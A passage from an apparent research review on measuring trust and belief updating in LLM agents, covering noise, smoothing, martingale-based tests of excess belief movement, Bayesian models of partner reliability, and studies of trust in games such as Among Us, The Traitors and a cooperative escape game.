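The mean absolute change could miss a small effect on one speaker because, with seven players alive, only one rating in seven is about the speaker. When the speaker used friendly, inclusive language throughout, village players rated it 0.08 points lower than in the controls, which would change the average over all ratings by only about 0.01. Only a signed measure of the speaker's own ratings could detect such a shift. The 0.08 difference may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many effects and did not correct this one for multiple comparisons.

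### Movement from the measuring procedure

*WOLF* does not store an observer's latest suspicion directly. After each statement, the software calculates

stored score = 0.7 × latest suspicion + 0.3 × previous stored score

This is called exponential smoothing. If the suspicions are independent noise around a fixed belief, smoothing reduces the average size of the changes to 0.7/√1.3, or about 61%, of its unsmoothed value. A noise floor of 0.113 would fall to 0.069, although the observer's answers would be just as noisy.

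Smoothing affects evidence and noise differently. For the series in the first table, with a stored score of 0.3 at the first vote, smoothing lowers the alternating crewmate's volatility from 0.15 to 0.085 and leaves its Brier score at 0.415. The rising crewmate's volatility falls only to 0.134, and its Brier score worsens from 0.205 to 0.236 because its stored suspicion lags behind its actual suspicion.

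The prompt can also affect how much trust scores move. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents in a repeated game see their current trust rating and assessment of each player before they give a new rating. An agent that treats the old rating as a starting point may change it very little. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation, also shows agents their old scores but tells them not to simply copy those scores. This instruction could make scores change even when nothing relevant has happened.

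Showing an agent its previous score can also turn noise into lasting error. If the agent starts from its last report and adds a new random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 each time, the score's volatility is about 0.08. That is lower than the 0.113 expected if each report added an independent error of the same size to a fixed belief. But the errors accumulate, and after ten updates the score has a standard deviation of about 0.32, ignoring the limits of the scale.

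The rating scale also affects how volatile trust appears. *When Agents Lie* uses trust ratings from 1 to 5, so the smallest possible change is a quarter of the range. An agent whose trust shifts slightly may report no change, or it may cross a rounding boundary and report a change that looks large.

### Vote switching in *The Traitors*

Curvo measures the stability of trust through votes. In each game, three traitors hide among ten players, all played by the same model. Trust network stability is the share of players who vote for the same person as in the previous round, and vote switching is the share who vote for someone else. The two always add up to 1, so they give the same information. The table gives averages over ten games per model, and "faithful" means the players who are not traitors.

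| Model | Stability | Vote switching | Faithful players voting for their most common target | Faithful votes that hit a traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

Curvo reads DeepSeek's low stability as a sign of highly volatile trust, but the game's rules could be a simpler explanation. The player with the most votes leaves after every round, so everyone who voted for that player has to choose a new target, as does anyone whose target dies during the night.

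On average, 83% of DeepSeek's faithful players voted for the same target. If the group then ejected that target, at most 17% of the faithful players could have repeated their vote. The corresponding limits are 27% for GPT-4o-mini and 42% for GPT-4o. These limits are rough, because the group does not always eject the faithful players' most popular target, and the stability figures include traitors. Still, they suggest that DeepSeek's stability is low partly because its players agreed on a target. DeepSeek's faithful players also voted for traitors far more often than GPT-4o's did, and they had to switch targets each time they ejected one.

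Random voting would still produce some stability. Nine players vote in the first round, after the first night's killing. If they vote at random, about two-thirds choose someone who survives the vote, and six-sevenths of those targets also survive the next night. A random voter then has a one-in-six chance of choosing the same person again, so stability would be about 0.10. GPT-4o's result is the same, though random voters would repeat themselves somewhat more often in later rounds, when fewer players remain.

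Votes can also switch while trust stays the same. A player who suspects Anna most, Ben second and Carla third might vote for each in turn as the previous one leaves the game. That player would have a stability of zero without ever revising a suspicion. A better measure would count only voters whose previous target is still in the game, and would compare how often they switch with how often they change their votes when asked again without new evidence.

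### Measuring the noise and removing it

The same principle works for trust scores. At each vote, the researcher copies the agent's conversation several times, as Karpov and colleagues did for their questions, and asks each copy for its trust scores. Each copy contains the same evidence and cannot see the others' answers. The copies must use the same model version, prompt and temperature as the game, and the researcher must record their scores before any smoothing.

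Subtracting the noise floor (the average difference between repeated answers) from the volatility does not recover the real movement, because absolute changes from noise and from movement do not simply add. Suppose a crewmate's belief moves by 0.15 between votes and its reports have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its measured volatility would be about 0.171. Subtracting the noise floor of 0.113 would leave 0.058, little more than a third of the real movement.

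If the noise is independent of the belief and of the noise in other reports, the mean squared change between votes is the sum of a part from movement in belief and a part from noise. In this example, the mean squared change between votes is 0.0425, and the mean squared difference between two answers at the same vote, which measures the noise part, is 0.02. Subtracting leaves 0.0225, the square of 0.15, for movement. With real data, this remainder is an estimate and can be negative by chance, so the researcher should average it over many players and games.

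Averaging the repeated answers also helps. With five answers per vote, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 falls to 0.045, and the noise's contribution to volatility falls from 0.113 to 0.050. Neither method removes noise that has already entered the agent's history through earlier scores. To measure that noise, researchers have to replay the game from an earlier point, as Li and colleagues did, which also changes some of the evidence.

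An agent that always answers 0.5 would pass any test of repeatability, so researchers also need to check that scores move when they should. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) combines the two checks in a different setting, with five repeated measurements per scenario. Paraphrases, reordered information and irrelevant additions should leave the result unchanged, while omissions and contradictions should change it. In *Among Us*, researchers could reword a crewmate's observations in one copy of the conversation and add a witnessed murder in another. The crewmate's trust in the murderer should stay within measurement noise in the first copy and fall sharply in the second.

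## How much a rational agent's trust should move

A single series of trust scores can rarely show that an agent changed its mind too often, because even a perfect reasoner sometimes gets misleading evidence and has to reverse itself. But Bayesian theory limits how much a rational agent's beliefs can move on average across many series. This limit follows from the martingale property, the rule that a rational agent's expected future belief equals its present belief.

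### The martingale property

In a game with five crewmates and two impostors, a crewmate starts with the base-rate suspicion of 1/3 that player 3 is an impostor. Before the next vote, it will find out whether player 3 was near the latest body. Suppose impostors are near the body 60% of the time and innocent players 20% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the crewmate's suspicion should rise to 0.6 if player 3 was there and fall to 0.2 if not.

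The crewmate can also work out how likely each result is. The probability that player 3 was near the body is 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.2, or 1/3. The crewmate's suspicion therefore has a 1/3 chance of rising to 0.6 and a 2/3 chance of falling to 0.2. The fall is twice as likely as the rise but half as large, so the expected suspicion is still 1/3.

A rational agent's present suspicion should equal the average suspicion it expects to hold later. An agent that breaks this rule loses accuracy. If a crewmate's suspicion at the next vote will be well calibrated and, on average, 0.1 higher than it is now, reporting the higher number now would improve its expected Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01.

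Some philosophers doubt that rational beliefs must obey the rule. Kevin Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's political beliefs often change in predictable ways, and he thinks it can be rational to foresee which way one's own beliefs will move. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view. The dispute matters less for trust scores in games, because researchers grade those scores against known roles and predictable drift makes the grades worse.

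### The movement theorem

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019; published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2021) turns the martingale property into a test of whether beliefs move too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a Bayesian with a correct prior, expected belief movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. Movement is the sum of squared changes in belief. The uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at certainty. Both quantities are the same whether the belief is expressed as trust, p, or suspicion, 1 − p.

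The proof starts with a single update from p to p′ and subtracts the uncertainty reduction from the movement:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)]

= p′² − 2pp′ + p² − p + p² + p′ − p′²

= 2p² − 2pp′ − p + p′

= (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The second line multiplies out the brackets, the third cancels p′², and the last factorises the result. The agent already knows p when it makes the first report, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. The other factor, p − p′, averages zero by the martingale property, so the product also averages zero, whatever kind of evidence arrives.

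The difference between the two quantities is called excess movement. It is positive when a belief moves towards 0.5, negative when it moves away, and zero when it stays the same (p′ = p), so its average measures a tendency to drift back towards maximum uncertainty.

For a longer series, the uncertainties of the reports in between cancel out when the updates are added up. Expected total movement is then the uncertainty of the first report minus the expected uncertainty of the last. If the agent eventually learns the truth, the final uncertainty is zero and only the first term remains:

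expected total movement = p₀(1 − p₀)

For a crewmate that starts at 1/3, this is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. The table follows the crewmate from the earlier example until the crewmate learns player 3's role.

| Where player 3 was, and its role | Suspicion over time | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the body, impostor | 1/3, 0.6, 1 | 0.200 | 0.231 |
| Near the body, innocent | 1/3, 0.6, 0 | 0.133 | 0.431 |
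| Elsewhere, impostor | 1/3, 0.2, 1 | 0.133 | 0.658 |
| Elsewhere, innocent | 1/3, 0.2, 0 | 0.533 | 0.058 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | | 0.222 |

If the crewmate learned the player's role at once, the movement in its belief would be 4/9 for an impostor and 1/9 for an innocent player, which also averages 2/9. Receiving more evidence before then would change the individual belief paths but not the average movement. Augenblick and Rabin note that the equality still holds if the researcher records only some of the beliefs. Volatility, by contrast, depends on how often researchers question the agents.

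### Movement and the Brier score

An honest, calibrated report of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is also the report's uncertainty. For a rational agent, expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in the Brier score. In the example, learning where player 3 was moves the suspicion by an average of 0.036 in squared terms and lowers the expected Brier score by the same amount, from 0.222 to 0.187.

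Researchers who know the roles can check this by adding the true role as the final value of every series. The squared size of that final step is the squared error of the last report. For rational crewmates that start at 1/3, the average movement up to the last report plus the Brier score of that report must therefore equal 2/9. If their last reports score 0.15, their average movement before that should be about 0.072.

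Calibration alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a forgetful crewmate judges player 3 only by the latest round, reporting 0.6 if player 3 was near the body and 0.2 otherwise. If each player's whereabouts depend only on its role, the reports are perfectly calibrated and score 0.187 at every vote. But the suspicion changes by 0.4 between consecutive votes 37% of the time, which adds an average of 0.06 of movement per update without improving accuracy. After the first piece of evidence and four more rounds, total movement averages 0.274, more than the 0.222 a rational crewmate would average by the time it knew the role.

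### The limit on volatility

Trust volatility averages absolute changes, but the theorem limits it too, because the mean of the squared changes is never smaller than the square of the mean absolute change. A mean absolute change of 0.33, about what SocialGrid's crewmates had, therefore implies movement of at least 0.33², or 0.11, per update. Starting from 1/3, two such updates use almost all of the 0.222 of movement that the theorem allows on average. A rational crewmate could move that much only if its third report were practically certain and correct every time, and its trust hardly changed afterwards.

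The same reasoning gives a general limit. Over n updates, the square of a series' volatility is at most its movement divided by n. Averaging over many series gives

expected volatility ≤ √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) ≤ 0.5/√n

The last step uses the fact that p₀(1 − p₀) is never more than 0.25.

| Updates | Limit for a prior of 1/3 | Limit for any prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.354 |
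| 4 | 0.236 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.158 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

In the previous section, the crewmate that worked out every role over four updates needed a volatility of at least 0.111. A rational crewmate in such a game would therefore have an average volatility between 0.111 and 0.236.

These limits assume that the researcher fixes the number of updates in advance. If that number depends on what happens in the game, as it does when players die, squared changes are safer to use. The limits also apply to the average change, not the total. Augenblick and Rabin point out that the sum of absolute changes has no fixed ceiling, because a rational belief can make a very large number of tiny steps.

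### Testing for excess movement

It is hard to show from a single series of trust scores that an agent is irrational, even if the scores are erratic. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational agent starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth, its movement (the sum of its squared changes in belief) will exceed 2.69 in at most 5% of cases. For a prior of 1/3, their formula gives a cutoff of 2.54. Independent random scores between 0 and 1 add an average of 1/6 per update, so pure noise would take about 15 updates to reach 2.54. These cutoffs are conservative, and Augenblick and Rabin think the true value for a prior of 0.5 is closer to 1.31.

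Their main test pools many updates and checks whether the average excess movement differs from zero by more than chance. As a rule of thumb, they recommend using this test only when total movement is at least 3. They also divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction, a ratio that equals 1 for a rational agent.

Human forecasters, a betting market and an algorithm provide reference values for this ratio. Across 593,218 forecasts of geopolitical events by 3,408 people, the ratio was 1.20, or 20% too much movement. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had a ratio of 1.05, which fell to 1.01 when very small trades were excluded. An algorithm that predicts baseball results had a ratio of 0.93.

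The ratio can be very sensitive to forgetting. Augenblick and Rabin simulated agents that saw 20 signals, each right 75% of the time. The ratio was 1.27 for an agent that gave the log-odds of every new signal 25% too much weight, and 0.73 for one that gave them 25% too little. But it was 2.44 for an agent that discounted the log-odds of its existing belief by 25% before each update. The forgetful crewmate makes a similar but more extreme error, because it discards the old evidence entirely.

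A ratio near 1 can also hide errors that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. They overreacted when a signal was right less than 60% of the time and underreacted when it was right at least two-thirds of the time. An agent in *Among Us* might overreact to a player standing still and underreact to a strong alibi.

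Researchers could look for such errors by testing different kinds of updates separately, but they have to choose the groups before seeing the evidence. Selecting only the votes that follow a witnessed murder would be a mistake, because suspicion of the murderer ought to rise at every one. Augenblick and colleagues avoided this problem in market data by grouping updates by the time left until the outcome. In a hidden-role game, updates could be grouped by vote number instead.

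### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the martingale property with a regression. They gather many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a straight line:

change in belief = slope × earlier belief + constant

The slope is called the Martingale Score, and a rational agent's expected score is zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low beliefs tend to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

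Although the two tests look different, they are closely related. If the average change in belief is zero, the formula for excess movement becomes

average excess movement = −2 × slope × variance of the earlier beliefs

Entrenchment therefore appears as a positive slope with too little movement, and overreaction as a negative slope with too much movement. Researchers can calculate the slope only if earlier beliefs differ from one another, so they cannot calculate it for the first update if every crewmate starts at 1/3 for every player.

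He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models. The models forecast events, considered contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided from abstracts and reviews whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, and GPT-4o assigned a belief to each step.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes relating the change in a belief to its current level were positive. The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a slope of 0.037, a belief of 0.8 would rise by about 0.022 more at each step than a belief of 0.2. Debate seemed to help with forecasting, where 12 of the 18 debate slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched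 model.

All three negative slopes in step-by-step reasoning came from paper review with the prompt that told models to argue only for their existing belief. This is puzzling because that prompt should have produced the strongest entrenchment. Its average slope across all the experiments was 0.082, compared with 0.075 for no prompt and 0.072 for one that encouraged critical thinking.

In forecasting, set-ups with larger slopes also had worse Brier scores. A slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, which is the score for always answering 0.5, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score above 0.25. He and colleagues describe this link as causal, but their evidence is a correlation across set-ups, controlling for model, prompt and reasoning method. They acknowledge that they did not show the link for paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy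 to serve as ground truth.

Using a judge could also bias the slope. GPT-4o saw all the steps of an argument at once and, for each step, entered the belief it thought was justified up to that point. If later steps influenced its earlier entries, those entries would already contain part of the coming change, and the slope would be positive even for a rational reasoner. Two human raters agreed well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, but they did the same task and could have been influenced in the same way.

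### Agents that receive new evidence

The models in that study reasoned without receiving new evidence between steps, whereas a crewmate usually learns something between votes. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the crewmate's situation. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 searched a large set of combinations for the best protein variant, chemical reaction or material. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of candidates to test and then saw the results, which the software looked up in existing data.

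Akke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to read 13,484 records of the models' reasoning and estimate the probability that the model assigned to each ingredient or setting being in the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from the batches that the models chose, then applied both tests with corrections for noise.

Both methods of measuring belief pointed to overreaction. Excess movement was positive and the slope was negative at every step. This held whether the ingredients were given full chemical names, generic labels, or unrelated words such as "birch" and "Lamborghini". Beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones.

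Akke and colleagues suggest that models become entrenched when they have strong prior knowledge and no new data, and overreact when a few noisy results arrive. This would explain why their findings differ from those of He and colleagues. However, a wrong prior can produce the same pattern as overreaction. A model that is too confident about an ingredient before it sees any results should move towards the middle once it sees them. This could account for some of the large first update. It explains the version with unrelated words less naturally, because the model had no good reason to prefer any option at the start, though it might have formed unfounded preferences anyway.

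The judged beliefs were also inaccurate, with Brier scores of about 0.30. Akke and colleagues counted an option as good if its average result was in the top third, so reporting 1/3 for every option would have earned a better score of about 0.222. This comparison is harsh because the judge was estimating something else, the chance that an option belonged to the single best combination. Many good options don't belong to it, so a low probability for them could be correct.

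### How noise imitates overreaction

Both tests can make a rational agent with noisy reports look as if it overreacts. Suppose each report is the agent's true belief plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². The change between two consecutive reports contains both errors, which add 2σ² to the expected squared change. The errors also lower the expected measured uncertainty by σ² at each report, but this cancels out when we subtract one uncertainty from the other. The noise therefore adds 2σ² to expected excess movement at each update.

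Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the previous section, adds 0.02 of movement per update. A crewmate whose underlying belief stayed at 1/3 would use up its average allowance of 0.222 in about eleven updates. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 at a belief of 0.5 to explain the human forecasters' excess movement. They considered that much noise implausible for people, but it may be less implausible for some language models.

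Noise biases the regression slope downwards for a similar reason. If a crewmate's report happens to be too high at one vote, the next report will probably be lower, even if its belief stays the same. The error raises the earlier report and lowers the measured change, which creates a negative relationship between them. For a rational agent, the slope approaches

−σ² / (variance of true beliefs + σ²)

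If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. The average slope that He and colleagues found in forecasting was positive and less than a fifth as large. They did not correct for noise, so independent errors by their judge would have made the models look less entrenched than they were.

Akke and colleagues remove the bias from the slope by bringing in the report before the earlier one. Its error is independent of the errors in the next two reports. They calculate

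corrected slope = covariance of the change with the previous report / covariance of the earlier report with the previous report

They correct movement using the fact that two consecutive changes share the error in the report between them. That error raises one change and lowers the other, so noise makes the product of the two changes average −σ². Multiplying the average product by −2 gives an estimate of the 2σ² to subtract from movement. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, had already estimated noise in option prices from prices within the trading day and removed it from excess movement.

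The corrections worked on a simulated rational agent with noisy reports. In 300 simulated campaigns, they changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and reduced excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

The correction for movement can remove too much because it assumes that consecutive changes in true belief are unrelated. This holds for a rational agent but not for one that overreacts and then reverses itself. The forgetful crewmate is an extreme case, because its suspicion varies around a fixed average for each role, exactly as noisy reports would. The correction would subtract all 0.06 of its movement per update and reduce its slope to zero, so the crewmate would pass both tests. Because the correction can hide real overreaction, the overreaction that Akke and colleagues still found after applying it is more convincing, provided that the judge's errors were independent.

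The repeated questioning described in the previous section avoids this problem because it measures noise without assuming anything about how true beliefs change. It would distinguish the forgetful crewmate, who would give the same answer each time, from a noisy one, whose answers would vary.

Rounding matters too, but its effect is less predictable. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding reports to the nearest 10% raised a rational agent's ratio from 1 to 1.09. Rounding to the nearest 5% could put the ratio slightly above or below 1, depending on how reliable the signals were.

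### When the equality fails

The equality holds only on average, so large movement in one match may reflect bad luck. In the example at the start of this section, a rational crewmate's movement ranged from 0.058 to 0.658. A league should therefore pool many games and, as with the Brier score, resample whole games to find the margin of error.

A wrong prior can make good updating look irrational. Suppose two of the other six players are impostors, and a trusting crewmate suspects each player at only 0.1 before learning every role. Its average movement is 1/3 × 0.81 + 2/3 × 0.01, or 0.277, about three times the 0.09 expected under its prior. The crewmate updated correctly, but its initial suspicion was too low.

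The test can also miss a wrong prior. If a crewmate starts at 0.5, as SocialGrid's prompt encourages, its first update has zero excess movement, however large the update is, because 2p − 1 is zero at p = 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin simulated agents that started at 0.6 when 0.5 was correct. With 100 series, their test detected the error only 6% of the time, about as often as it would reject a rational agent. Testing whether the average change was zero detected it 52% of the time. In a hidden-role game, adding up a crewmate's opening suspicions would reveal the error before the first update.

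Leaving out players who die breaks the equality between average movement and average uncertainty reduction, even for a perfect reasoner. At the opening vote, a crewmate gives each of the six other players a 1/3 probability of being an impostor. An impostor then kills one of the six, and the crewmate correctly raises the probability for each of the five survivors to 0.4. Among the survivors, average movement is 0.004 but uncertainty rises by 0.018, so excess movement is 0.022 per player. When the victim, whose probability falls to 0, is included, average movement and average uncertainty reduction are equal at 0.022.

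SocialGrid's agents score only living players, so a researcher testing them would have to add the final value for each victim. Players who leave in other ways need the same treatment. More generally, researchers must choose which series to include using only information available before the scores changed. Selecting the players who attracted the most accusations, for example, would favour series with large movements.

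An agent can pass the test without using all its evidence. A crewmate that ignores the whole match and always reports 1/3 has no movement and no uncertainty reduction. If the researcher adds the true roles at the end, both averages become 2/9, so the crewmate still passes. Augenblick and Lazarus note that a person can ignore some signals and still satisfy the martingale property. A low Brier score is needed to show that the agent learned something.

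Finally, the theorem applies to beliefs about a fact that does not change. Player 3's role is fixed for the whole match, so a rational crewmate becomes more certain of it on average as evidence accumulates. A partner whose reliability changes can create new uncertainty at every encounter, so a rational agent's trust in that partner may keep changing for as long as they work together.

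## Trust that follows a partner over repeated encounters

When agents work together repeatedly, an agent is usually predicting what its partner will do next, such as whether the partner will answer correctly or keep a promise. The trust score T is then the probability that the partner's next act will be good. Each round has an outcome y (1 for good, 0 for bad) and a squared error of (T − y)².

A single long partnership can supply enough outcomes to check whether an agent's trust scores are calibrated. Even an agent that knows its partner succeeds 90% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.09, where a perfect score is 0. How much an agent should adjust its trust after each outcome depends on whether the partner's reliability can change.

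### Two models of a partner

The simplest model assumes that the partner has a fixed but unknown success rate. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, which statisticians call a Beta(1,1) prior, the trust score after s successes and f failures should be

trust = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

Trust becomes steadier as a partner's record grows. After two successes, one failure lowers trust from 0.75 to 0.60. After eight successes, one failure lowers it only from 9/10, or 0.90, to 9/11, or 0.82.

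Lost trust also takes longer to rebuild when the score was higher before the failure. After one failure, a partner needs nine successes to return from 0.82 to 0.90, but three to return from 0.60 to 0.75. In general, the number of successes needed to undo a failure equals the odds of success before it. The order of the outcomes does not affect the final score.

Trust must be calculated differently when a partner's reliability can change. Suppose a reliable partner succeeds 95% of the time, an unreliable one succeeds 50% of the time, and the partner has a 5% chance of switching between the two states each round. After a long run of successes, the agent should put the probability that the partner is reliable at 0.901, so its trust should be 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.901, or 0.905. Trust never reaches 0.95 because the partner may have just become unreliable.

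If the partner then fails, the probability that it was reliable in that round falls to 0.475 by Bayes' theorem. After allowing for another possible switch, the probability that it will be reliable in the next round is 0.478, so trust falls to 0.715. If an unreliable partner could never recover, one failure would lower trust from 0.903 to 0.696.

| Model and earlier record | Before the failure | After the failure | After 1 more success | After 3 | After 5 |
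|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, two successes | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Fixed rate, eight successes | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
| Changing partner, long run of successes | 0.905 | 0.715 | 0.780 | 0.862 | 0.893 |

With a changing partner, trust falls further but also recovers faster, because old evidence loses its relevance.

The better reaction depends on whether the partner has become less reliable. If the failure was a slip by a partner that still succeeds 95% of the time, lowering trust to 0.715 would add 0.055 to the expected Brier score for the next round, compared with 0.017 for lowering it to 0.818. If the partner had become unreliable, the larger drop would be better, adding 0.046 instead of 0.101.

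### What volatility can show without a model

Over the six updates in the table, an agent using the changing-partner model has a volatility of 0.061. An agent that assumes a fixed rate and has seen eight successes has a volatility of 0.023. Given their assumptions, both respond correctly to the same outcomes, so the difference doesn't show that either is erratic.

*Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment that illustrates the same problem. Larger surprises led to faster learning in blocks where the underlying situation could change, but to slower learning in blocks where surprises were isolated outliers.

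The fixed-truth benchmark from the previous section does not apply to a changing partner, because each trust score concerns a different act. In the example above, a rational agent with a trust score of 0.905 expects its next score to average 0.887, since the partner may change. Each round, the agent's expected score moves a tenth of the way back towards the long-run average of 0.725. The regression that He and colleagues use would give a slope of −0.1, which looks like overreaction even though the agent is rational.

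If the partner's success rate is fixed, the martingale property still holds. With a Beta(1,1) prior, average total movement cannot exceed 1/12, or about 0.083. This is a third of the 0.25 limit for a yes-or-no fact given a starting probability of 0.5, because the partner's next act remains uncertain even after the agent has learned the success rate.

A trust score also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An agent that has seen two successes and an agent that has seen 29 successes and nine failures should both report 0.75. One more failure should lower the first agent's trust to 0.60 but the second's only to 0.73. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when a long series of numbers jumped from an average of 300 to 700, a language model's average prediction adjusted quickly, but the spread of its predictions took longer to settle. A single trust score would not show that remaining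 uncertainty.

Even without a model of the partner, volatility can reveal elicitation noise, and scores that stay flat after many relevant outcomes suggest that the agent may not be revising them, provided the scale leaves room for change. Judging whether a revision was too large or too small requires either a stated model of the partner or enough later outcomes to check the revised score.

### Trust measured by costly checking

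*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much agents pay to check a partner, rather than by asking them for trust scores. Four agents play an escape game in which each holds one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers to form a password. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer to another puzzle but not the answer itself. For one coin, it can open that puzzle and solve it.

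Any agent can volunteer a password. If the password is right, every survivor escapes, and if it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. The same model plays agents A, B and C, while a script controls whether agent D answers correctly.

Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a copy that kept no memory between games. Chen ran at least 50 games for each memoryless copy, five runs per model with a reliable D, and ten runs of 11 games for each schedule of failures. The table shows the three agents' combined average number of checks per game. The numbers in brackets are the approximate number of checks on D, calculated from the total and D's reported share.

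| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 (1.18) | 1.33 (0.16) | 2.11 (0.52) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 (1.25) | 2.20 (0.53) | 2.19 (0.54) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 (0.20) | 0.42 (0.06) | 1.18 (0.56) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 (0.08) | 0.63 (0.00) | 2.76 (0.76) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 (0.28) | 1.15 (0.07) | 2.32 (0.46) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 (1.58) | 5.69 (1.38) | 5.17 (1.12) |

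When D was reliable, the first four models cut their checking by 58% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut it less, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that change is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

The total number of checks is an imperfect measure of trust in D because it includes checks of the other agents and falls when games end sooner. One Opus agent noted that everyone was escaping in a single round, and agents rarely check D's puzzle before the second round. Fewer checks could therefore reflect better coordination as well as greater trust.

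Chen concludes that, after D fails, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrate their checks on D, while the two Claude models re-check the whole team. Chen bases this on D's share of checks compared with the share in memoryless copies of the models. The comparison with a reliable D suggests otherwise. Sonnet checked no more after an early failure than without one. Opus made 0.78 more checks per game, and about 46% of the increase went to D, although D held only one of the four puzzles. After one failure, all four models checked D between 0.5 and 0.8 times per game. Much of the apparent difference between the models comes from how seldom GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked D without any history.

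To test how failure affects established trust, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail in games 4 and 5. In games where D was right, Opus's checking averaged 2.51, compared with 1.33 in runs where D never failed, and Sonnet's averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. These averages include the three games before the first failure, so they combine checking while trust was still forming with checking after it had broken. The runs with a reliable D also continued until behaviour settled, while the runs with failures stopped at 11 games. The extra games could have lowered the averages for the reliable D.

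Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Checking of a reliable D fell within a few games, but it fell only gradually when D had failed in the first game. Chen compares this with the human tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones, but a fixed-rate Bayesian shows the same pattern. Its trust reaches 0.75 after two successes if the partner has never failed, but takes five if the partner failed first.

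The effect of the failures' timing is harder to explain. After failures in games 1 and 2, 57% of Sonnet's checks and 53% of Opus's went to D. When the failures came in games 1 and 5, the shares were 24% and 37%, even though the second failure was more recent.

The fixed-rate model gives the same trust from game 6 onwards under both schedules. The changing-partner model, starting with even odds that D is reliable, predicts trust of 0.69 by game 6 after the adjacent failures and 0.57 after the separated ones, which is the opposite of what happened. Chen suggests that agents carry trust as a compressed story, in which two adjacent failures become "D is unreliable" but two separated ones do not.

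Alternatively, agents may have missed the later failure. The game never announces that D was wrong, so agents have to infer it from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death, and they can't tell from a death whose answer was at fault. An agent that had stopped checking D by game 5 would have had less evidence against D. Checking the logs for how often agents detected each failure could settle this.

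Models also differed in how long suspicion lasted when failures followed an established record. In games 9 to 11, Opus directed 39% of its checks at D if the failures had come in games 4 and 5, and 55% if they had come in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 instead checked D more after the later failures (92%) than after the early ones (82%), as did Gemini 3.1 Pro (43% and 21%). These figures come from ten runs per schedule, and the later failures were also closer to the games being measured.

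Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score under every schedule. In the games with failures, 99% of its deaths came from random elimination when nobody volunteered. The result depends on a rule that makes delay deadly, and the study does not calculate the best amount of checking. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) does calculate it, for a different set of tasks.

### Trust ratings in repeated games

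*When Agents Lie* tracks how much agents say they trust each other alongside how they behave. Five agents play one of six economic games for ten rounds. Each agent announces what it will do, then secretly chooses its action. After seeing everyone's choices, it rates the others from 1 (will definitely defect or lie) to 5 (reliably follows through). GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 each played every game in groups of identical agents, with 20 trials per game.

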